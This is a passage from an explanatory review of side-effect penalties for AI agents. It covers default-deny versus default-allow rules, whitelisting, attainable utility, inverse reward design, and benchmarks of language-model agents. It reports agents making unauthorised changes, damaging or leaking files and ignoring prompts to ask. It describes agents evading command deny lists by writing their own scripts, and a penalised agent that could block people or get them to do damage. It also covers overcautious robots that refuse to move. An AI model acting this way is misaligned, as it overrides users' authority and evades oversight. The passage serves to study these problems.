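| Work | What changed between training and test | Kind of novelty | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | positions of the start, the harmful surfaces, puddles and pedestrians | familiar surface in a new place | types of surface, features |
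| Anand and Saisubramanian | states the robot had not asked about | mostly familiar surfaces in new places | task, features, types of harm |
| Srivastava | order and number of events in a trip | new combination | types of event, size of the grid |
| *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* | layout of the walls | familiar object in a new place | the rule about distance |
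| *ILCL* | randomly generated environments | familiar features in a new place | the relevant features, supplied to every method |
| *TW-CRL* | position of the goal | familiar features in a new place | the maze task and its traps |
| Yue and colleagues | task reward, rate of random moves | slightly new consequences of the same action | what the agent must avoid |

None of these tests contains a new type of object that people might mind damaging.

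### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents, which follow written instructions to operate email, files or web pages, meet far more varied situations than a robot on a grid. They usually have no separate penalty for side effects, because the same network handles the task and whatever caution it has learned. Outsiders also rarely know which side effects came up in training. Tests of these agents are therefore only indirect evidence about learned penalties. They measure how often an agent causes unwanted side effects, but they can't establish that those effects were new to it.

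*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a controlled test with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program replays everything the agent did and flags any change that is not on the list. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

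The tasks contain four kinds of trap:

| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous request | forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which | 38.8% |
| overreach | commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer the customer | 11.0% |
| wrong target | replying to a look-alike email | 7.8% |
| cascade | sending unrequested invitations to outside partners after moving a meeting | 6.5% |

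The rate for ambiguous requests is high even though the instructions told every model to ask when a request was unclear.

Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This includes runs on the ambiguous tasks, which count as achieved automatically because they have no goal to check. On the other 156 tasks, the rate is 4.1%.

Agents overstepped about twice as often when the item they had to change was linked to others. The rates were 22% for items in a series or thread and 21% when related items were in another tool, compared with 9% for isolated items and 11% when the agent could reach outsiders. This resembles the sliding rug because a familiar action, such as cancelling a meeting, has wider consequences when the meeting is part of a series. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

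In a smaller study of 115 tasks, a prompt that required confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models but also lowered their success rates by 13–17 percentage points. All these figures measure whether changes were permitted, not how much harm they did. Permission is partly a matter of judgement. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority.

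Programming agents need a different way to define authorised changes, because nobody can list in advance every file that a task might touch. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) treats an outcome as unintended if it meets all four of these conditions: the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have finished without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it comes from the agent misreading the request or taking too much liberty. For example, making a script executable may be part of the job, but letting every user of the machine modify it generally isn't.

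*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits, reported from actual use, in which agents damaged or exposed files. Overwriting and other writes account for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. People report accidents but not uses where nothing went wrong, so these percentages show what kinds of harm occur but not how often agents cause them.

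### Leaving out whole types of effect

An experimenter can test how a penalty handles novel effects by holding back a whole type of effect. For example, the experimenter deletes every answer about rugs, fits the penalty again, and gives the robot a task in which the most efficient plan ruins a rug but a modest detour avoids it. If the robot ruins the rug, the penalty has missed that type. The experimenter then restores the answers about rugs and repeats the test with the next type.

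The result of such a test can depend on how the designer numbered the surfaces, as a single decision tree for the box-pushing robot shows. Suppose the tree receives the surface as an ordinary number, with 1 for the rug, 2 for the doormat and 3 for bare floor. Without the answers about the rug, the tree splits between 2 and 3 and gives the rug the doormat's penalty of 5. Without the answers about the doormat, it splits at exactly 2. Common software puts a value on the boundary into the lower group, so the doormat gets the rug's penalty of 10. If the designer had numbered the rug 4 instead of 1, the tree would have grouped each held-back surface with bare floor and given it a penalty of 0.

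Two types are clearly too few to distinguish generalisation from luck. If a penalty misses a fraction p of all types, the probability that it misses none of n independent types is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for larger n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 95% confidence, then, a penalty that misses none of n types has a miss rate below about 3/n:

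| Types held back without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss among 30 types raises the bound to about 15%.

Here n is the number of types. If the robot avoids the rug in 10,000 different cells, n increases by only one, because the model treats all those cells alike. Similarly, for the office tests, *Task Success Is Not Enough* bases its margins of error on the 47 templates behind the 201 tasks, and it recommends that anyone who trains on the tasks hold out whole templates for testing.

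The types also have to be reasonably independent. Ten colours of rug, for example, are closer to one type than to ten. The bound also holds only for the population from which the experimenter drew the types. For agents that operate a computer, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists unintended behaviours that could be a starting point, including stopping a running program, using up the memory, changing the network settings and completing a purchase. If seven behaviours were held back from training and the penalty missed none of them, the bound would still be 35%, so a useful test needs a longer list.

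The test should also include unfamiliar things that are harmless, because otherwise a robot that penalises everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. With the original numbering, if the experimenter holds back the answers about bare floor, the tree gives bare floor the doormat's penalty of 5. The robot may then take a long detour to avoid a surface that nobody minds it crossing. The experimenter should report these false alarms separately from the misses.

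Someone other than the designer should choose the object types for the test, and only after the designer has fixed the model's features. A designer who knows that the test includes drawings can add an input for wet ink, and the robot will then do well on drawings without handling other unfamiliar objects any better.

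## Forbid or permit what was never seen

Nobody knows how often a learned penalty misjudges unfamiliar things, because nobody has tested one with whole types of effect held out of training. The designer of the box-pushing robot still has to decide what it should do when it reaches the drawings. So far its behaviour there has depended on accidents, such as how someone numbered the surfaces, but the designer can set a rule instead.

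Under *default-allow*, the agent penalises only the effects that people have called harmful. Under *default-deny*, it penalises or refuses every effect that people have not accepted. The two rules disagree on exactly those effects that nobody has judged.

### The two rules in practice

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot starts with default-allow, marking every action as harmless before it asks its first question. After each round of answers, it retrains its classifier and replaces every mark with the classifier's prediction, even for states it hasn't asked about. From then on, an unfamiliar surface gets the classifier's prediction instead of the default. A designer who wants default-allow or default-deny to hold for the drawings therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar things.

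In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed a planner that forbids changes by default. They describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box, whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean. Features are *free* if the robot may change them and *locked* if it may not. The planner starts with these labels for only some features, and it treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

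Their planner chooses numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. It maximises the total reward, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), under the condition that

x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

Further conditions keep the visits consistent with how the world moves. Because the forbidden states are excluded, no reward can make the robot enter one. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Another goes through a doorway, past a box that the robot would have to move and that may contain something fragile, and through a second door it would have to open. A longer route avoids the boxes but still goes through the second door. The user hasn't mentioned the carpet, the boxes or that door, so the robot takes none of these routes.

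A softer version of default-deny, called *whitelisting*, appeared the same year in *Worrying about the Vase* by TurnTrout (the pen name of the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner). It allows a few kinds of change and penalises the rest. The agent divides the scene into objects and keeps a probability for each thing an object might be. When its action shifts probability from one class to another, it receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless that change is on the whitelist. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards, and a collision reverses these figures. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the penalty is 0.8 times some constant.

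The whitelist comes from examples, such as videos, of acceptable changes. Entries have a direction, so approving the repair of a vase does not approve breaking one. If the whitelist allows a to become b and b to become c, it also allows a to become c, even if nobody looked at that combined change.

TurnTrout also sketched a version without fixed classes. A trained network represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects should lie close together. The penalty for a change from z₁ to z₂ is its distance from the nearest approved change:

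D(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, a) + d(z₂, b) ], over all approved changes a → b

Suppose the space is a line and the only approved change runs from 2 to 3. A change from 2.1 to 3.3 is close to it and gets a penalty of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A change from 7 to 3 gets 5 + 0 = 5. The formula doesn't include the size of the change itself, so a faint scratch that moves an object from 7 to 7.01 gets 5 + 4.01 = 9.01, which is oddly more than the penalty for turning the object into something quite different at 3. TurnTrout offered this only as one possible formula and said the idea needed more investigation.

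The experiment used the version with classes. TurnTrout generated 100 random grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and rewarded two agents for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking anything. The agents' simulated object recognition gave the true class a confidence of about 0.8, with varying amounts of noise. The ordinary learner broke over 80 vases. At reasonable noise levels, the whitelisting agent finished every grid without side effects. At higher levels, it failed up to about ten grids. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but the grids were tiny, and every object in them belonged to a class the agent already had.

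### The argument for forbidding

The case for default-deny rests on these premises:

- People cannot list every harmful effect in advance.
- They can list or demonstrate the effects that a task needs, because there are far fewer of them.
- The agent can tell whether an effect is on the list.
- If an acceptable effect is missing from the list, the agent loses a better plan and nothing worse happens.
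- Losing a better plan is less bad than causing harm.

If all of these hold, the agent should refuse anything nobody has approved. TurnTrout's main conclusion is that an incomplete whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities but not behave unsafely.

People almost certainly can't list every harm, but whether they can list the changes a task needs depends on the task. Turning off a switch changes the switch, the robot's position and perhaps a door. A commenter on TurnTrout's post pointed out that making money and winning a war unavoidably have a great many side effects. A whitelist for those tasks would have to contain a detailed account of what people value, and an agent that had such an account wouldn't need the whitelist. TurnTrout replied that whitelisting is a second line of defence for when nobody is sure that the agent's main objective is right.

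Default-deny relies on the agent recognising unapproved effects, which it may fail to do. TurnTrout admits that a whitelisting agent would incur no penalty for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive. The drive is still a drive afterwards, so no probability moves between classes. Smearing the drawings would also go unpenalised if the robot classifies them as "paper", because smeared paper is still paper. TurnTrout also notes that an agent could make a change so slowly that the method mistakes it for sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot has a complete model of the world. If the model has no feature for the state of the drawings, however, the robot has nothing to lock. Default-deny therefore forbids only the unapproved changes that the agent can represent, and it permits all others even though nobody approved them.

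An incomplete whitelist is therefore safe only if the list of classes is nearly complete. TurnTrout explicitly assumes that the classes describe the vast majority of harmful effects, at least indirectly. This is weaker than requiring a label for every harm, since one class called "drawing" would cover smearing, tearing and soaking. But a new type of object can still violate it.

### When refusing does harm

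The premise that a missing entry costs only a better plan fails in several ways.

Doing nothing can be harmful. Under default-deny, a robot that hasn't been told it may touch the stove will leave a pan boiling over. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) assumes that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. This works well enough for carpets and boxes, but it excludes the pan and most other cases in which inaction is the dangerous choice.

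The task can also become impossible. In a 2018 experiment, Zhang and colleagues scattered ten carpets over a 6-by-6 grid but kept the left column and top row clear, so that the robot always had at least one permitted route. The 2020 paper drops this guarantee. A robot that stays still changes nothing, which the paper calls trivially safe, so the paper also requires the robot to reach the goal. The robot then either finds an acceptable route by asking questions or reports that none exists.

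In a small example from the same paper, a default-deny robot that asks no questions never moves, even though the user might accept one of its routes. Every route to the switch changes feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3. The user would allow a change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to each of the others with probability 0.6. If these permissions are independent, at least one route is acceptable with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.42.

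Whitelisting penalizes an agent for changes in what it believes about objects, even when someone else causes them. If the artist comes in to collect the drawings, "drawings on the floor" becomes "bare floor". That change is not on the whitelist, so the agent has a reason to keep the artist out. TurnTrout calls such an agent *clingy* and considers this the most serious gap in the method. If the penalty is large compared with the reward for the task, the agent's best plan may be to protect every object in the room before starting the task. A commenter identified a dilemma about how far into the future the penalty should extend. If it covers only immediate changes, the agent doesn't care whether all the vases fall over after it has finished. If it also covers distant consequences, the agent might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient goes on changing things for years.

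One fix is to penalize the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. A follow-up post by TurnTrout, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, explains why this isn't enough when people react to the agent. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had stayed idle, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. In TurnTrout's improved version, the agent simulates the future at every step with and without its next action, and is penalized once for each effect that appears only with the action and that also occurs in the end. The agent is then no longer penalized for people's own decisions, but it can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. TurnTrout suspects that this trade-off is fundamental, but allows that a better formula might exist.

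A list of approved changes would need to contain accurate knowledge of causes for each task, which a reader of that post thought was a lot to ask. For example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks a few steps later. Whether the list should allow "vase beside belt" to become "vase on belt" depends on where the belt goes. In a vase factory, it may lead to the next stage of production.

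The hard lock and the penalty also differ in how far the agent goes to avoid an unapproved effect. TurnTrout points out that Zhang and colleagues' robot would do anything to avoid one, even take an enormous detour, whereas a whitelisting agent accepts one if the reward is large enough. A finite penalty therefore limits wasted effort, but it also lets a valuable enough task override the default.

### The price of each mistake

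The last premise's comparison of a lost plan with a harm can be put in numbers. Suppose crossing the drawings does 10 units of harm if somebody minds, and going round them loses 2 units of value. Let p be the probability that somebody minds. Permitting the crossing does 10p units of harm on average and forbidding it loses 2, so permitting is better only if p is below 0.2. In general, the threshold is d/h, where h is the harm and d is the value lost by taking the detour. If there is no detour, d is the value of the whole task.

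p depends on the kinds of things people leave lying around, so it can't be estimated from the labels for rugs, doormats and floors. A designer might estimate it from a test with types held back from training. If three of 30 unfamiliar types were harmful, p would be roughly 0.1, which favours permitting. But that conclusion assumes every harm is equally bad. If nine unfamiliar objects in a hundred do harm of 10 and one does harm of 1,000, the average harm per object is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, more than five times the loss from the detour. The rare severe case makes forbidding the better choice, and a test of 30 types would probably miss it.

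Repetition works in the other direction. Suppose the robot will meet the same type of object n times, and that after the first harm somebody tells it to stop. Permitting then costs h once and a detour on each later occasion, but only if the object was one that people mind. The average cost is p(h + (n − 1)d). Forbidding costs nd whatever people think. Permitting is cheaper if

p < nd / (h + (n − 1)d)

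With a detour cost of 2, the thresholds are:

| Encounters with the type | Harm of 10 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.091 |

For mild harms that come up often, default-allow is better even if people object to most unfamiliar effects, because the robot can learn from one dirty doormat instead of avoiding harmless surfaces for years. For severe harms, default-deny is better even when the probability that people object is quite low. The calculation assumes that someone notices and reports the first harm, and that a robot under default-deny never learns that its detours are unnecessary. The second assumption is realistic if nobody watches the robot closely, since people have little reason to correct a robot that has damaged nothing. A robot that can ask has a third choice, discussed in a later section.

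A single default for all unfamiliar effects therefore works poorly. Forbidding those likely to be severe and permitting the rest would be better, but the robot would need a way to tell them apart without labels.

### Whether the effect can be undone

Reversibility is one possible basis for deciding whether to permit an effect that was never seen in training. If the robot can put a moved box back with 1 unit of effort, an objection adds a loss of about 1, plus any inconvenience in the meantime. A detour that takes 2 units is then hardly worth taking, even if someone is sure to object. Smeared ink can't be undone, so the loss isn't limited in this way.

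Zhang and colleagues allow for this with *revertible* features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them before the end. A door is a typical example, because closing it again takes a single step. They also suggest treating a feature as revertible when the user's real preferences are more complicated, which they consider the cautious choice.

But their own introduction gives the counterexample of an open door that may let the cat escape. The door is easy to close again, but the cat may not come back, so reversing the robot's action doesn't reverse everything that followed from it. A robot also has to know whether it can undo a change, and it may not know this about an unfamiliar object. A designer could have the robot treat an effect as irreversible until it has seen that effect undone, but this is default-deny again, applied to reversibility.

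The designer also has to decide how closely a restored state must match the original to count as undoing an effect, because, as TurnTrout observes, nobody can ever restore the exact physical state of the world. An identical replacement may do for a doormat but not for a child's drawing. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more general measure of the loss, which counts how many of the states reachable at the start are still reachable instead of trying to restore one particular state. Estimating it directly requires checking every pair of states, or 100 million pairs for a world with 10,000 states.

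### A penalty that needs no labels

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the count of reachable states with a smaller set of test goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task or with what people want. The agent then pays for actions that change how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

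R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary rewards and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. Smashing a vase lowers the attainable value of one from 8 to 3 and leaves the other at 6. The average change is 2.5, and with λ = 1 the agent pays 2.5. Because of the absolute value, it would pay just as much for an action that increased its prospects.

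The reasoning is that destroying things tends to leave fewer ways to achieve many goals, including goals that the people affected haven't stated. The penalty is small for actions that are easy to reverse, because the agent can still get back to where it was.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid, creating or removing patterns for reward. Green patterns bring no reward, but walking past one can set off a chain of changes. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The agent used a single auxiliary reward, which nobody chose with green cells in mind. A network trained on what the agent saw while wandering at random produced this reward by compressing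 the agent's view of the grid to one number.

The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| creating patterns, easy version | higher | 28% |
| creating patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| creating patterns, with random new cells appearing | 111% | 39% |
| removing patterns, easy version | about the same | about 75% |

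A simpler penalty, for any difference from the initial state, led to fewer side effects in some tasks where the environment did not change on its own. Where new cells kept appearing at random, agents using this penalty usually earned no reward.

These results are encouraging for a penalty that receives no human judgements, but they come mostly from levels the agents had trained on. Turner and colleagues also varied the number of training levels in the easy version of the first task. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the method's worst setting caused fewer than PPO. This held when every episode took place in a new level, which is the closest the study came to testing novelty. Those levels had new layouts but used the same types of cell.

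The strength of the penalty has to be right as well. With λ at 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes similar experiments on SafeLife, with a side-effect penalty of varying strength. In the task of removing patterns, performance collapsed once λ reached about 0.35, and side effects fell only after that, so no setting gave both. In the task of creating patterns, the overall score was

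75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored lower, so an agent that causes 39% of the harm PPO causes can still be worse than an idle one.

In a third task from the same experiments, the agent had to get past either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones that soon recovered from any disturbance. No setting of the penalty produced an agent that reliably chose the yellow side. As a fallback for unfamiliar objects, the penalty therefore doesn't separate fragile ones from robust ones, as the break-even calculation requires.

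A designer could still combine the two kinds of penalty, using human answers for effects that people have judged and attainable utility for the rest. Neither set of experiments did this. The designer would have to put both penalties on one scale, since a 10 for a rug and a change of 2.5 in the value of an arbitrary goal have no common unit. The drawings would also remain a problem if the network that supplies the auxiliary reward was trained in rooms without them, because its training would not determine how its output responds to smeared ink.

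### What people have left undisturbed

Shah and colleagues' *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the state it finds is already some evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that nobody has walked on. People must have been walking around it, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw them do so.

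The 2019 algorithm takes the histories that could have led to the present state and calculates which preferences would make such a history likely. It assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their preferences, but don't always choose the best one. For the drawings, the robot might start with a probability of 0.1 that people mind damage to them. Someone who is indifferent to damage steps on the drawings on 30% of trips across the room, and someone who minds does so on 1%. The robot then looks at the drawings and finds them clean.

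| Trips since someone put them there | Probability of clean drawings if people mind | Probability if they don't | Probability that people mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |

With the threshold of 0.2 from the single encounter above, the robot should cross the drawings after one trip and go round them after three. This requires no labelled drawings and no earlier experience with them, so this kind of evidence can settle some cases that more feedback about rugs could not.

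The method requires a model of how people behave and a rough idea of how long the object has been there. It provides little information about drawings that somebody put down a minute ago. It can also overestimate an object's value. A cobweb in a high corner is undisturbed because nobody can reach it, and the method would overvalue it unless the model of people included their height. The method can make the same mistake with an object that people want gone but haven't yet removed.

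The original method has to simulate every possible past, which is feasible only in small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive simulation with trained networks that run backwards from the present state. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from a policy that had mastered it. One state can therefore carry a lot of information about what someone was doing, but recovering a skill is a different problem from judging whether an unfamiliar object matters to anyone.

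### Permission rules for coding agents

Users of coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a person's computer, can see the choice of default. These agents commonly have three lists, with commands on the allow list running immediately, those on the ask list waiting for the user to confirm them, and those on the deny list never running. The default is what happens to a command on none of the lists. If it runs, the agent is default-allow. If it waits for confirmation, the agent is default-deny, but the user can approve the command, so a request left unanswered overnight has the same effect as a refusal.

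These lists contain commands, but people care about their effects. A user may allow the command that runs a project's tests, and in another project the same command may first empty a database. As with the sliding rug, a familiar action has new consequences. Denying the command that deletes files is no safer, because this kind of deny list allows by default any command it doesn't name, and the agent can write a short program that deletes the files.

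Rules about effects are harder to get around. For example, the surrounding software can block changes to anything outside the project's folder, whichever command the agent uses. This restriction might have prevented some of the reported incidents in which the harm reached beyond the project, but it doesn't protect the files inside the folder.

In the office tasks, the prompt that required confirmation made unauthorised changes rarer but also lowered the models' success rates. A model can also fail to follow such a prompt. Software can instead block a command until the user confirms it, whether or not the model complies. This safeguard depends on the user reading each request, and someone who has confirmed fifty harmless commands in a row may well confirm the next without looking.

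## Keeping several hypotheses about the penalty

A default gives the robot one answer for the drawings, regardless of what people have said about other surfaces. The robot could instead keep every penalty that fits what people have said, including the weights (10, 5, 0, 0), (10, 5, 0, 10) and (10, 5, 0, 1000). These differ only in the weight on the drawings, so the robot can tell that it doesn't know the penalty for the drawings and avoid them for that reason.

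Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, *inverse reward design*, along with their lava grid world. It starts from a reward function a designer wrote, whereas the box-pushing robot starts from people's answers, but both have the same gap. A reward is a negative penalty, so a low weight here marks something bad.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot with a training world of dirt, grass and a target in mind. Her function is a *proxy* for the true reward, which is what she actually wants. An ordinary robot maximises the proxy in every world. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, given the world she wrote it for. Alice chose the proxy because it makes the robot behave well in that world, so any other reward function that leads to the same behaviour there is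 just as plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners take it to suggest that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Let w be a candidate for the true weights and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world if it maximised w̃, and adds up the features it would meet on the way, such as six dirt cells and no grass. These expected totals are φ̃. The probability that Alice would write w̃ if w were the truth is

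P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The product w·φ̃ is the true reward of the behaviour that her proxy produces. The number β describes how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a large β she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy she could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the totals that each one produces. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of w once the robot has seen the proxy:

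P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

where P(w) is the prior.

Suppose the training world offers two ways to the target, one over six dirt cells and one over two dirt cells and two grass cells. Half of the proxies Alice might write send the robot over the dirt and half through the grass, and hers sends it over the dirt. Take β = 1 and three candidates that start out equally probable:

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True reward, dirt route | True reward, grass route | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
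|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, −10) | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 43% |
| (−1, −3, +10) | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 43% |
| (−1, −1.5, −10) | −6 | −5 | 0.27 | 13% |

Here 0.88 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸). Alice's choice makes a grass weight of −1.5 less probable, because the route through the grass would have been better under that weight. But lava weights of −10 and +10 remain equally probable, since neither route contains lava. If the lava weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. The same is true of w₄, the weight on the drawings, when the evidence consists of answers about rugs and doormats.

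The same would happen if Alice had thought of lava and deliberately written −10 for it. The robot would ignore the −10, just as it would ignore a zero she had never thought about, because the number made no difference to its behaviour in the training world. For the robot to take her −10 into account, she would also have to include lava in the training world.

Most of the computational difficulty comes from Z(w). It differs between candidates, so the robot can't drop it as a constant. It also sums over every proxy Alice could have written, usually infinitely many, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find its φ̃′. Common sampling methods avoid a posterior's overall constant by comparing two candidates at a time, but each comparison here still needs Z(w) for both. Statisticians call such problems *doubly intractable*.

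Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each and adds up the results. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all routes through the training world, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from demonstrations). The robot computes how it would behave under Alice's proxy, then infers the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

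### Planning for a bad case

A posterior doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Suppose the prior for the lava weight is uniform between −1 and 1. Its average is 0, so a planner that maximises expected reward treats lava as neutral. If a short cut crosses two lava cells, and the way round replaces them with six dirt cells at −0.1 each, the short cut scores 0 on average and the way round scores −0.6. The robot therefore drives into the lava.

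In inverse reward design, the robot instead draws several weight vectors from the posterior and plans for the worst one. The lowest of n draws from this prior averages −1 + 2/(n + 1), or about −0.82 for ten draws. The short cut then scores about −1.64, so the robot goes around.

This method can fail by chance. Going round is better only if the lowest draw is below −0.3, and all ten draws are above that with probability 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. The range of the prior matters more. If going round lost 3 instead of 0.6, no number of draws would keep the robot off the lava, because two cells at −1, the lowest value in the prior, lose only 2. The designer therefore still has to decide how bad an unknown thing might be, as with the harm h in the break-even calculation for defaults.

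The robot can look for the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. With weights w₁, w₂, … drawn from the posterior, the two versions choose the route ξ that maximises

whole route: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

each step: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Suppose lava and ice are both unfamiliar surfaces. One sampled hypothesis gives lava −1 and ice +1, and the other gives the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both hypotheses, so its worst-case total is 0. Taking the worst case at each step and adding the results gives −2, even though neither hypothesis penalizes both surfaces.

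Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust, although it looks unreasonably pessimistic. They suspect this is because of the small number of draws. Suppose there are five unfamiliar surfaces, each with an even chance of a negative weight in any draw. With ten draws, there is a 27% chance that at least one draw is negative for all five surfaces, but a 99.5% chance that every surface is negative in at least one draw. The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because each state has a single worst reward and ordinary planning methods still apply.

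Planning for the single worst draw is a harsh standard. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider it overly conservative for a robot to avoid every new patch of red flooring in case it is lava. They want a car to treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, but think a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford to worry less. Their planner maximises

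λ × (average over all hypotheses) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst hypotheses)

where the worst hypotheses are, for example, the worst 5% for the plan in question. With the uniform prior, the worst 5% of lava weights lie between −1 and −0.9 and average −0.95. The short cut then scores −1.9(1 − λ), so the robot goes round if λ is below about 0.68. A designer can choose λ by how much harm the machine could do, which is more sensible than letting it depend on the number of draws.

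### Compared with what?

Worst-case planning has a less obvious weakness. Adding the same amount to every option under a given hypothesis never changes which option is best under that hypothesis, so nothing in ordinary planning fixes the zero point. The worst case does depend on it:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 2 | **2** |
| Action B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
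| A, measured from B | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| B, measured from B | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot picks A with the original numbers, but it picks B when the same preferences are measured relative to B. The reference option always scores 0, so the robot picks it unless another option beats it under every hypothesis.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first is the robot's starting state, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second is the average of the features it would have met in training, which makes it try to repeat what it would have done there. The third compares each route with the other available routes. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps closely enough that a similar route usually existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

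The starting state can be a bad reference. If someone switches the robot on while it is standing on the drawings, the drawings score 0 under every hypothesis. Bare floor scores w₃ − w₄, which is uncertain because w₄ is uncertain, so the cautious robot has a reason to stay on the drawings.

Brown and colleagues show how much the reference matters, using a grid of white and red cells whose penalties are unknown. A demonstrator leaves the grid by walking only on white, and the agent draws 2,000 reward functions from its posterior. In the top right corner, where there is no demonstration, the shortest way out crosses red. When the agent maximises its reward under the worst 5% of hypotheses, it cuts through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a large penalty and the way round has more of them. When it uses the same posterior but maximises the difference between its own reward and the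 demonstrator's under the worst 5%, it avoids red completely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that in the second case the agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure and tries to do better where it is confident.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without a prior. Their agent considers every reward that fits the feedback and minimises its largest possible loss, which for planning means the shortfall from the best policy available in the new environment under the same reward. In the lava example this criterion gives a surprising answer:

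| Lava weight | Loss from crossing | Loss from going round |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 2.6 |

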